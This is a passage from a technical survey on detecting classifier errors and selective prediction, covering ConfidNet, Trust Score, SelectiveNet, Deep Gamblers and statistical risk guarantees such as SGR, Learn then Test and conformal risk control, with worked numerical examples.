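| 80, read as 50 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 60, read as 50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The largest output ranks the misread 80 above one of the correct answers, while the true-class probability ranks both errors below both correct answers.

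If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the answer must be correct, because no other label can have a higher output. If it is below 1/k, where k is the number of labels, the answer must be wrong, because the largest of k outputs is at least 1/k. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. For example, a model that gives a 50 sign outputs of 0.38 for the correct label and 0.32 and 0.30 for the others classifies it correctly, but the true-class probability is lower than that of the misread 60. Corbière and colleagues found very little of this overlap on CIFAR-10.

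The clean separation is not yet evidence for the method, because calculating the true-class probability requires the correct label. The failure label would separate errors perfectly for the same reason. What matters is how well a network can estimate the true-class probability from the image alone. ConfidNet does this in four steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze it.
2. Run it on labelled images and record the softmax output for each correct label.
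3. Feed the classifier's internal features into a small network of five layers. Train this network to output the recorded number, by minimizing the squared difference.
4. Copy the classifier's feature layers and train the copy further, together with the small network. The original layers stay frozen, so the classifier's answers do not change.

In use, the output of the small network is the confidence score.

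Even a perfectly trained ConfidNet would not always rank answers in the best order. Because it minimizes squared error, it would output the average target for inputs that look the same. If the softmax outputs were the actual probabilities of the classes, that average would be the sum of their squares. An input with outputs of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 would score 0.52, and one with 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 would score 0.46, although the second answer is slightly more likely to be right.

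### Trust Score

Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, needs no past errors. It compares the classifier's answer with the labels of nearby training examples. For each class, it first discards the training examples in the sparsest regions, which may be outliers. It then calculates

Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

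where each distance runs from the new input to the closest remaining example. Suppose a classifier reads a sign as 50. If the closest 50 in the training data is at a distance of 6 and the closest 80 is at a distance of 3, the score is 0.5, which is a warning. If the closest 50 is at a distance of 2 and the closest other sign at 8, the score is 4.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees with it when the score is low. They note that this does not guarantee that the score will detect misclassifications, because even the best possible classifier makes errors.

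Trust Score beat the classifiers' own confidence on five small datasets. On one digit dataset, its lead shrank as training made the network more accurate. It gave little or no improvement on larger image datasets, and Jiang and colleagues call CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". One likely reason is that distances become less informative when the inputs have many features.

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) compared both methods with softmax in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs:

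| Test images | Softmax | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), simple network | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.872 |

ConfidNet was best on all four, but the gains were modest. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers on CIFAR-10, it accepted 45% of errors, compared with 49% for softmax.

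### SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers

Two other designs train the classifier and its reject option together. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argue in *SelectiveNet* that a network can do better if it needs to answer only some of its inputs. They compare such a network to a student who may choose five of ten exam questions and so studies only the five easiest topics. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes SelectiveNet as the first work to change a network's architecture for selective classification.

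SelectiveNet has three outputs, or heads, that share the same features. The prediction head gives the label. The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the system answers if g is above a threshold. An auxiliary head also predicts the label, but only during training. The loss for the first two heads is

(Σ gᵢ × ℓᵢ) / (Σ gᵢ) + 32 × max(0, c − average g)²

where ℓᵢ is the prediction loss on training example i and c is the target coverage. The first part is the average loss on the examples that the network selects, and the second is a penalty for selecting too few.

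Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. If g is 1 for all of them, the total is 0.65. Lowering g to 0.2 for the last image reduces the first part to 0.31 and the average g to 0.8. With a target coverage of 80%, there is no penalty. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 0.32, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

The auxiliary head learns from all the training examples. Without it, the network would focus on a subset of them before it had learned useful features, and could settle on the wrong subset.

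On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 2.43% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for softmax, or about 219 errors among 9,000 accepted answers instead of 260. At 80% coverage, the risks were 0.86% and 1.05%. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate network for each coverage, so a developer who wants to change the coverage and keep the full benefit has to train another network.

*Deep Gamblers* (2019) adds an extra label for abstaining and trains the network like a gambler with a fixed budget. The outputs for the ordinary labels are bets, and the output for abstaining is money kept back. A bet on the correct label pays o times the stake, and all other bets are lost. The loss is

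−log(o × p_correct + p_abstain)

which falls as the gambler ends up with more money. If the network never abstains, this is the usual classification loss plus a constant, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes.

Suppose the payoff o is 1.5. For the digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, splitting the budget evenly between the two labels leaves 0.75 whichever is right, while betting nothing leaves 1. For a clear 4, betting everything on 4 leaves 1.5. An ideally trained network bets nothing unless some label has a probability above 1/o, here about 67%. This is the threshold in Chow's rule when the penalty for a refusal is 1 − 1/o.

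Accepting or refusing answers based on the network's outputs can require more confidence than this. *A Systematic Analysis* gives a rule that accepts an answer if the payoff o times the answer's output is greater than the abstention output. With two labels and a payoff of 1.5, the rule accepts an ideal network's answer only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

### Too few errors to learn from

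An accurate classifier makes few errors, so a failure predictor has few examples of errors to learn from. The traffic-sign committee described earlier misclassified 0.54% of its test images. At that rate, a developer would need about 185,000 labelled images to collect 1,000 errors, and many of those errors could come from the same few physical signs.

Training a failure predictor on the classifier's own training images requires no new labels, but the classifier has already learned from those images and makes few errors on them. One of Corbière and colleagues' networks was right on 95.56% of its CIFAR-100 training images but only 65.96% of held-out images. The training errors may also differ in kind from errors in use, because an image that a network still gets wrong after repeated training on it is more likely to be mislabelled or odd than one it gets wrong in use.

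Confidence scores also differ between training and test images. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a softmax threshold to accept 75% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it accepted only 64% of the test images. A predictor that learns from confidence scores on training images may therefore be badly adjusted for new ones.

Held-out images contain the right kind of errors, but fewer of them. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet both ways, holding out 10% of the images in the second case. They measured the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of true errors among rejected outputs over all detection rates (higher is better):

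| Test data | Softmax | ConfidNet, from training images | ConfidNet, from held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 37.7% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 35.1% | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| House numbers | 48.2% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| Road scenes (CamVid), each pixel classified | 48.5% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

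On the three digit-classification tasks, the predictor that learned from held-out images did worse than softmax. For MNIST, the held-out tenth of the training set was 6,000 images, and the model, with an accuracy above 97%, misclassified fewer than 180 of them. On CIFAR-100, the model misclassified about 1,700 of the 5,000 held-out images, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 it misclassified among the other 45,000, and the predictor did slightly better when it learned from the held-out images.

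The large gain in the first row is also uncertain. In the 2020 follow-up, with five training runs, the average gain over softmax on that task was 12.5 percentage points instead of 19.7.

The main argument for training a predictor on the true-class probability is that errors are scarce. The failure label is the same for every correct answer, but the true-class probability distinguishes a correct answer at 0.55 from one at 0.99, so the predictor also learns from the correct answers. On CIFAR-10, training on failure labels with a standard classification loss gave 48.0%, compared with 49.9% for the true-class probability and 45.4% for softmax. The true-class probability and its loss therefore account for a bit less than half of ConfidNet's gain over softmax on CIFAR-10.

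Another remedy is to train on images from outside the task. *OpenMix* (2023) uses such outliers and reports that the resulting network detects both misclassifications and unfamiliar inputs well. Outliers are easier to collect than errors because nobody has to find cases the classifier gets wrong. But they are a substitute for errors on familiar inputs, so a developer still needs real errors to test the network.

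Errors are less scarce for many language models. The smaller Gemma 3 model described earlier got about 40% of the MMLU questions wrong, so 1,000 labelled questions would yield about 400 errors. A correctness predictor can use the language model's internal features to estimate the chance that an answer is right, much as ConfidNet does for an image classifier.

Correctness labels are harder to obtain when the answers are free text. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but a person or another model has to judge an explanation, and the predictor may learn the judge's mistakes. The predictor may also learn which topics the language model often gets wrong instead of which answers are wrong. It would then do well on a test that mixes topics but poorly at separating right from wrong answers within one topic.

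### Comparisons with plain softmax

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They used the same network design and regularization for all the scores so that differences in the classifier would not distort the comparison.

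None of the scores, including ConfidNet and DOCTOR, consistently beat softmax. DOCTOR is based on the sum of the squared softmax outputs, which is what an ideal ConfidNet would learn from a classifier with true probabilities. Trust Score did well on some collections but clearly worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less well. Softmax itself was far from adequate. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every collection, but on most of them it missed a very high share of errors even when it rejected 20% of correct answers.

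The comparison was not entirely fair to ConfidNet. Bernhardt and colleagues skipped the last training step, fine-tuning the copied feature layers, which had added one to two percentage points in Corbière and colleagues' tests. The breast ultrasound collection was also very small, with about 156 of its 780 images used for testing, so a classifier with 74% accuracy made only about 40 test errors.

Jaeger and colleagues included ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers in FD-Shifts, the benchmark described earlier. The table gives the AURC on ordinary test images, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better). For the last two columns, they averaged the softmax outputs over 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout.

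| Images | Softmax | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, abstention output | Averaged softmax, ordinary training | Averaged softmax, Deep Gamblers training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 62.3 | 143 | 101 | 52.6 | 54.8 |
| Everyday photographs | 8.19 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 7.79 | 7.05 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 6.93 | 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.23 | 5.29 |
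| House numbers | 4.85 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 4.75 | 4.63 |

ConfidNet beat plain softmax on three of the six datasets and was much worse on wildlife photographs. On tissue slides it halved the AURC, although Jaeger and colleagues note that results on this dataset varied a lot between runs. They also confirmed that ConfidNet had a better AUROC than averaged softmax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but averaged softmax had the better AURC on both because averaging made the classifier more accurate.

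The last two columns help explain where Deep Gamblers' benefit comes from. Training the classifier and the reject option together can lower selective risk either by improving the answers or by improving the choice of which ones to refuse. Averaged softmax from the Deep Gamblers network beat the same network's abstention output on five of the six collections, and it beat averaged softmax from ordinary training on four. The new training loss therefore often helped, but the abstention output it was designed for was usually not the best score to use.

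SelectiveNet's results on CIFAR-10 don't show whether its selection head rejects errors better than the same network's softmax score, because Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with a separately trained classifier. A direct test would keep the SelectiveNet network and reject by its softmax score instead. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes such a variant, trained with a modified version of SelectiveNet's loss.

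### Information that softmax discards

The best argument for a separate predictor is that softmax discards information. In the CIFAR-10 network that Jiang and colleagues used, the last layer reduces 512 features to ten raw numbers. Two images with different features can produce the same ten numbers, and any score based on those numbers will be the same for both. A predictor that uses the features can tell the images apart. ConfidNet's copied feature layers can also learn to extract details from the image that the classifier ignores. Rabanser and Papernot's error predictor, described earlier, clearly outperformed softmax on the harder image collections, which supports this argument.

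The extra information matters most for confident, systematic errors, such as those of the network that learned from wrong labels to read an old style of 80 sign as 50. If its developer collected 200 correctly labelled photographs of these signs, a failure predictor could learn from them that 50 is wrong for this style, however high the softmax score.

However, the developer could add the 200 photographs to the classifier's training data and correct the error itself. A separate predictor makes more sense if the developer cannot change the classifier, for instance because it comes from a supplier. Much recent work improves the classifier's training instead. Li and colleagues describe training methods that combine techniques such as seeking flat minima and averaging a network's parameters, and their SURE+ extends one of these methods.

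### A detector for internal activations

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) uses information from earlier layers as well. The method records activations, the numbers that a layer passes on, at five points in an image classifier. It summarizes the activations at each point by their frequencies, their patterns at several scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, then processes the five summaries in order and estimates the chance of an error. Because errors are scarce, the recurrent network is also trained on rotated, noisy and deliberately manipulated images.

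Arunan J tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that was 94% accurate. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.79 over three training runs, compared with 0.505 for softmax. The individual runs gave 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so the second was no better than chance.

The softmax result is hard to believe. It means the score was no better than chance at separating errors from correct answers, whereas Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.937 for a classifier with almost the same accuracy on the same dataset. The paper's other baselines are also suspiciously poor. An ensemble scored 0.502, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.327, much worse than random ranking. Arunan J attributes the low values to the difficulty of finding errors among familiar inputs, but the other studies had the same task, so a mistake in the evaluation seems more likely.

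A second problem is that the natural errors used for training and evaluation both come from the CIFAR-10 validation set. If the two groups share images, the detector could score well by memorizing which images the classifier got wrong.

The paper also offers little evidence for its proposed mechanism. Its central claim is that the frequencies change more from layer to layer when the classifier makes a mistake. The average change was 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct answers, a difference so small that this measure alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.55. Removing the frequency summaries raised the detector's AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, though Arunan J cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time. With a smaller classifier, the detector's AUROC was 0.519, close to chance. If softmax had reached 0.937 in this experiment too, the full detector would have beaten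 it in only one of the three runs.

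## Statistical guarantees on accepted predictions

A developer turns a confidence score into a reject option by setting a threshold. The simplest way is to try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one that accepts the most answers while the observed error rate stays within a limit. That threshold tends to look safer than it is, because the developer picked it for its good result on one sample. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, found that such thresholds broke a 5% limit in 49–73% of simulated trials.

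Several methods replace the observed error rate with a guarantee. The developer chooses a limit r on the selective risk and a failure probability δ, then sets the threshold on a calibration set, which is labelled data kept apart from training. The guarantee is

P(selective risk > r) ≤ δ

The probability refers to the random draw of the calibration set. If 1,000 developers each drew their own set and used δ = 0.001, on average at most one would end up with a true selective risk above r, and none of them would know whether their own risk was above r.

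The limit applies to the average over all accepted answers, so the risk for one class or one kind of input can be much higher than r. The guarantee assumes that calibration examples and later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, an assumption that often fails in practice.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The 2017 method of Geifman and El-Yaniv, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), works with any trained classifier and any confidence score:

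1. Run the classifier on m labelled calibration examples and sort them by confidence.
2. Use the score in the middle of the list as the threshold. Count the accepted examples, k, and the errors among them, e.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk at this threshold.
4. If b is below r, move to a lower threshold, which accepts more answers. Otherwise move to a higher one. Each move halves the remaining part of the list, so the search takes about log₂ m steps.
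5. Return the last threshold and its bound.

The last threshold may be one that failed the test, so the developer still has to check that its bound is below r.

The bound in step 3 comes from inverting the binomial tail. If the true selective risk were b, the chance of seeing e or fewer errors among k accepted examples would be the left side of this equation:

Σ C(k, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(k − j) = δ′, summed over j = 0, …, e

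Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of k, and δ′ is the failure probability allowed for this one test. The solution b, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest risk at which a result this good would still have a probability of at least δ′. With 5 errors among 1,000 accepted examples, the observed risk is 0.5%, and the bound is about 1.05% for δ′ = 0.05 and about 1.6% for δ′ = 0.001.

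Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing, with δ = 0.001. For a target risk of 1%, the threshold accepted 78.6% of the test images with a selective risk of 0.92%. The risk on the test images stayed below the reported bound for all six targets they tried.

This was an impressive result in 2017, but the reported bound of 0.99% doesn't follow from the reported counts. The threshold accepted 78.22% of the calibration images with an error rate of 0.79%, which is about 31 errors among 3,911 images. For those counts, the equation gives a bound of about 1.5% with SGR's correction for the number of steps, and about 1.3% without it. If the true risk were 0.99%, 31 or fewer errors would occur about 12% of the time, not the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence requires. The test images don't establish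 the 1% limit either, because 36 errors among about 3,900 accepted images are compatible with a true risk from about 0.6% to 1.3%. The experiment therefore supports a 1% limit with much less than 99.9% confidence.

### Correcting for the thresholds tried

The binomial bound holds for one threshold chosen in advance, and each further threshold tried is another chance for it to fail. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) notes that searching L thresholds can raise the failure probability from δ to as much as Lδ. This worst case is pessimistic because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, so their bounds tend to hold or fail together. In the paper's experiments, though, uncorrected bounds did not reliably keep the risk within the limit.

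The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. The methods differ in how they count them. The last column below shows the fewest accepted examples, all of them correct, that can certify a 1% limit with δ = 0.001 and 5,000 calibration examples:

| Thresholds counted | Number | δ′ | Accepted examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed beforehand | 1 | 0.001 | 688 |
| The steps of SGR's search | 13 | 0.00008 | 943 |
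| A list fixed beforehand | 100 | 0.00001 | 1,146 |
| Every calibration score | 5,000 | 0.0000002 | 1,535 |

SGR's count of 13 tests is questionable because the labels determine which thresholds the search visits. If the first test passes, the search goes to one half of the list, and if it fails, to the other. Each search makes only 13 steps, but across different calibration sets it could visit almost any of the 5,000 scores. The proof adds up the failure probabilities of 13 tests as if the thresholds were fixed in advance.

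The count can be justified if stricter thresholds always have a lower true risk. If the search fails to certify a safe threshold, it moves to stricter ones, which are also safe. To reach a threshold that is too risky, the search must have certified every safe threshold it tested and rejected every risky one, so it can have taken only one route, of at most 13 thresholds. But the condition fails when a classifier makes confident, systematic errors. If it misreads one style of 80 sign with a score of 0.98, raising the threshold to 0.97 removes correct answers, keeps those errors and can increase the selective risk.

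SGR is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?*, the mass spectra study mentioned earlier, applies it with δ = 0.001. A developer who doesn't want to assume that risk falls steadily has two safer options. Zhou and Wang divide δ by the number of calibration scores, which covers every threshold the search could reach. *ShiftGuard* fixes a list of candidate rules before anyone sees the calibration labels, then calculates a binomial bound for each rule at a stricter δ′. All the bounds hold together with at least 95% probability, so the developer can pick the certified rule that accepts the most images. Even the strictest correction in the table needs only about 1.6 times as many accepted examples as SGR's, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds.

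### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice of threshold into a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the starting assumption is that the selective risk is above r. The developer certifies the threshold only if the calibration data would be very unlikely under that assumption, as measured by a p-value. For a reject option, the p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly r. It is at most δ′ exactly when the binomial bound is at most r.

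The procedure must keep the chance of certifying even one bad threshold below δ. The developer can then choose any certified threshold, even if the same data is used again to make the choice. The method doesn't require the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises, and it also works with losses other than right or wrong.

Dividing δ by the number of thresholds, known as the Bonferroni correction, is one way to control this chance. Another is fixed-sequence testing, which needs no division. The developer puts the thresholds in order before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to most lenient, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Suppose a classifier with a 2% error rate has 10,000 calibration inputs, and the developer wants a selective risk of at most 1% with δ = 0.05:

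| Coverage | Errors among accepted | Observed risk | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 5,000 | 0.20% | 0.34% | certified |
| 80% | 30 of 8,000 | 0.38% | 0.51% | certified |
| 90% | 50 of 9,000 | 0.56% | 0.70% | certified |
| 95% | 85 of 9,500 | 0.89% | 1.07% | stop |
| 100% | 200 of 10,000 | 2.00% | – | not tested |

The developer can use the threshold with 90% coverage. Based on observed risk alone, the developer would have chosen the threshold with 95% coverage, which may well be safe, but there isn't enough evidence to show that it is.

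*Calibrated Early Termination with Bounded Optimality Gaps for Constrained Vector Search* (2026) gives a short proof that several tests can each use the full δ. A threshold is bad if its true risk is above the limit. The procedure can't certify any bad threshold without certifying the first bad one in the order, and the chance of certifying that one is at most δ. The proof requires a fixed order, because otherwise the data could influence which bad threshold comes first.

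Stopping at the first failure can also leave good thresholds untested. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses alarms it classifies as false. At the first threshold in the order, it suppressed no alarms in 15 of 18 runs. With no cases to count, the upper bound is 100%, so a fixed sequence would stop immediately. An earlier version that used this order certified nothing in 45 attempts. Testing all 59 thresholds with a correction found at least one that passed in 17 of the 18 runs.

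A developer can avoid this by starting at a threshold that accepts enough examples to pass if none are errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, each with an equal share of δ. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies language models that may decline to answer, uses this variant because the Bonferroni correction can be too strict when neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers.

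These guarantees limit risk but not how many inputs the system refuses, so a system can meet them by refusing every input. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore bounds the selective risk from above and the coverage from below at the same time, for a rule chosen from a finite list.

### Conformal risk control

Some methods limit the average risk over all possible calibration sets instead. If half of all calibration sets lead to a selective risk of 0.2% and the other half to 1.8%, with the same coverage, the average meets a 1% limit, but half of developers have a system that exceeds it. A guarantee with δ = 0.05 would rule this out. A limit on the average is a weaker assurance because a developer normally calibrates once and then uses the result for a long time.

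Conformal risk control is the best-known method of this kind. It requires a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. Generalized risk, the share of all inputs that end as accepted errors, meets this condition, because a stricter threshold never adds an accepted error. For n calibration examples, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ r

The added 1 counts the next input as an accepted error. With 999 examples and a limit of 0.5%, the threshold may accept up to four errors, and the average generalized risk is then at most 0.5%. If the threshold were fixed beforehand, four accepted errors would support a limit of only about 0.9% with 95% confidence.

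Selective risk doesn't meet the condition because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If a system accepts 100 answers and one is wrong, its observed risk is 1%. If a stricter threshold then removes one of the correct answers, the risk rises to 1/99, or about 1.01%. Angelopoulos (2026) points out in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly on such losses.

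Angelopoulos extends the method to such losses. For selective risk, an accepted error has a loss of 1, an accepted correct answer has a loss of 0, and a refusal has a loss of r. The average loss is at most r exactly when the selective risk is at most r. Raising the threshold past an error lowers that example's loss from 1 to r, but raising it past a correct answer raises the loss from 0 to r.

The new guarantee depends on stability, meaning how little the result changes when one calibration example is left out. Let K be the largest number of ranks by which leaving out one example moves the threshold, and write E[K] for its average over calibration sets. The average loss can exceed r by at most

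β = 2 × max(r, 1 − r) × E[K] / (n + 1)

With r = 0.1, n = 1,000 and an average K of 3, β is about 0.005. K is usually small when the score ranks errors well, because the error rate then crosses the limit quickly as the threshold falls. If the error rate stays near the limit over a long stretch of the list, one example can move the threshold a long way.

Turning this into a limit on selective risk requires dividing β by the coverage. The paper's corollary leaves out this step, so its limit is too low for a system that refuses many inputs. At 50% coverage, the selective risk could exceed r by 2β. A developer can avoid the problem by requiring the average calibration loss to be at most r − β.

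Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy on accepted answers, repeating the experiment with 100 resamplings. The estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it with one. Learn then Test, with δ = 0.1, was much more conservative and its results varied more, because its guarantee has to hold for at least 90% of calibration sets instead of on average. The corrected version relied on an estimate of β from resampled data, and Angelopoulos leaves to future work a proof that such estimates are safe.

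Other papers disagree about how strong a guarantee on average selective risk can be. *LEC* (2025) subtracts r times the number of accepted answers from the number of accepted errors, and states a condition that it says is sufficient for any finite calibration set. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also uses a linear loss, but warns against presenting its result as a finite-sample guarantee, because the loss can rise as well as fall. It recommends checking the risk on many random splits of the data. The 2026 paper's position is more consistent with Angelopoulos's result, which needs the extra term β.

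*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) controls the average error rate in a batch of accepted answers. Each new answer gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of errors in the calibration set on which the model was at least as confident. A small p-value therefore means the answer looks unlike known errors. If there are m new answers and the model is wrong on a share q of them, about m × q × t errors will have a p-value below t. The method accepts the answers with p-values below t, using the highest t that keeps this estimate within the permitted share of accepted answers. On a set of difficult mathematics problems with a 5% limit, the error rate among accepted answers was 4.72%, compared with 11.32% for a rival method.

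### How many accepted examples a limit requires

The best possible calibration result is no errors at all. The binomial equation then reduces to (1 − b)^k = δ′, so certifying a limit r takes at least

k = ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − r))

accepted examples. Zhou and Wang work this out for 200 calibration examples and δ = 0.1. Dividing by all 200 possible thresholds gives δ′ = 0.0005. The system then needs 73 accepted examples without an error for a limit of 10%, and 149 for a limit of 5%. For 1% it would need 757, so 200 examples could never be enough.

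For small limits, k is close to ln(1/δ′)/r, so a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many examples. Errors increase the number required. With δ′ = 0.05 and a limit of 1%, the system needs 299 accepted examples if none are wrong, 473 if one is wrong and 1,049 if five are.

These figures depend on the exact binomial bound. A common alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ′)/(2k)) to the observed error rate. It is easy to calculate but does not account for rare errors varying less from sample to sample. In Zhou and Wang's example, it would require about 380 accepted examples for the 10% limit and 1,520 for the 5% limit, so 200 calibration examples would not be enough to certify even a perfect detector at either limit.

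A third option, the betting bound, treats the examples as a series of bets against the claim that the risk is high, and rejects the claim once the winnings are large enough. For a true error rate of 10% and 200 examples, Zhou and Wang found average 95% upper bounds of 18.7% with Hoeffding, 15.6% with betting and 14.3% with the exact bound. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) compared nine kinds of bound on four datasets and got the tightest results from betting combined with fixed-sequence testing, unless data from a related task was available. The exact binomial bound is hard to improve on for plain right-or-wrong errors at a single threshold, but betting also works when some errors are worse than others.

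An outside auditor may instead want to show that a system cannot meet a limit. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, consider a vendor who claims that at least one rule from an agreed menu reaches a given coverage and selective risk. To reject the claim, the auditor has to show that every rule on the menu fails, but doesn't need to correct for the size of the menu. If the claim is true, some rule meets both targets, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if the test wrongly rejects that rule.

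A larger menu of rules still takes more data, because some bad rule is likely to look good by chance. For rules that accept up to K separate ranges of scores, the number of examples needed grows roughly as K(1 − c)/(cγ²), where c is the required coverage and γ is the margin by which all the rules miss the limit. The audit needs fewer examples when the required coverage is high, because the vendor can refuse only a small part of the inputs and has fewer ways to avoid the errors. In simulations with K = 4, the extra data needed for the menu was 4.4 times lower at 90% coverage than at 50%.

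### Bounding the detection rate

A limit on selective risk can leave many errors undetected. For example, if a classifier has a 2% error rate, 90% coverage and a certified selective risk of 1%, accepted errors may make up 0.9% of all inputs, so the detection rate could be as low as 1 − 0.9/2, or 55%. A classifier with an error rate below 1% could meet the same limit without detecting any errors.

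A tester can bound the detection rate directly by collecting errors and counting how many the reject option catches. If the true detection rate were p, the chance of catching all n independent errors would be pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 59, this is 4.85%, so catching all 59 supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. This is the earlier formula, with errors in place of accepted examples and the share of missed errors in place of r.

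| Detection rate supported | Errors needed, all caught | Labelled inputs at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | 14,950 |

The last column gives averages. A sample of 2,950 inputs contains fewer than 59 errors almost half the time, and it takes about 3,600 inputs to be 95% sure of finding 59. More accurate classifiers need larger samples. At the 0.54% error rate of the traffic-sign committee described earlier, finding 59 errors would take about 10,900 labelled images on average. If the reject option misses one error, the tester needs 93 errors instead of 59 to support the same 95%.

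The developer must fix the threshold and the confidence score before drawing these errors. Someone who tries 20 different scores on the same 59 errors and reports the one that catches them all has had up to 20 chances to get that result by luck. The one exception is that, with a single score, the developer may set the threshold just above the most confident of the 59 errors, because the chance that more than 5% of all errors score even higher is again at most 0.95⁵⁹. This works only for that rule, and the resulting threshold may exclude most correct answers too.

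The p-values of Huang and colleagues give a guarantee that holds on average. Suppose the system accepts only answers that score higher than all 19 errors in a calibration set. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being accepted. The detection rate therefore averages 95% across calibration sets, but any one set of 19 errors has only a 62% chance of giving a true detection rate of at least 95%.

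A reject option with a true detection rate of 75% would pass the 59-error test about once in 24 million attempts, and one with a true rate of 99% would pass only 55% of the time. A developer who expects to pass therefore needs either a nearly perfect detector or a larger sample that allows for some misses.

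## Hard subgroups, correlated data and changing conditions

A certified limit on selective risk applies to the average over all accepted answers. Suppose a developer calibrates a traffic-sign classifier on images filmed mostly by day. The threshold refuses the same share of day and night images and accepts 10,000 in total:

| | Accepted | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
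| **Night** | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

If these are the true rates, the system meets a 1% limit, although about one in 18 of its night answers is wrong. A group that makes up a share w of the accepted answers can have a risk as high as r/w without breaking an overall limit of r. For the night images, this maximum is 10%. If a group makes up only 1% of the accepted answers, all of its answers could be wrong. A larger calibration set doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the estimate of the same average more precise.

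The average also depends on each group's share of the accepted answers. If night images make up 40% of them in winter, the selective risk rises to 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5.5% = 2.5%, even though the classifier is no worse on either group.

### When refusing more makes a group worse off

A stricter threshold usually lowers the average risk, but it can raise it for a hard group. Jones and colleagues showed in 2020, on five image and text datasets, that abstaining more often can widen the accuracy gap between groups and even lower a model's accuracy on some of them.

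To see why, give each answer a signed margin M. Its size is the model's confidence, and its sign is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold t removes every answer between −t and t, so the accuracy of the accepted answers is

P(M ≥ t) / (P(M ≥ t) + P(M ≤ −t))

Here are three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy, no refusals | Accuracy at t = 1 | Coverage at t = 1 |
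|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
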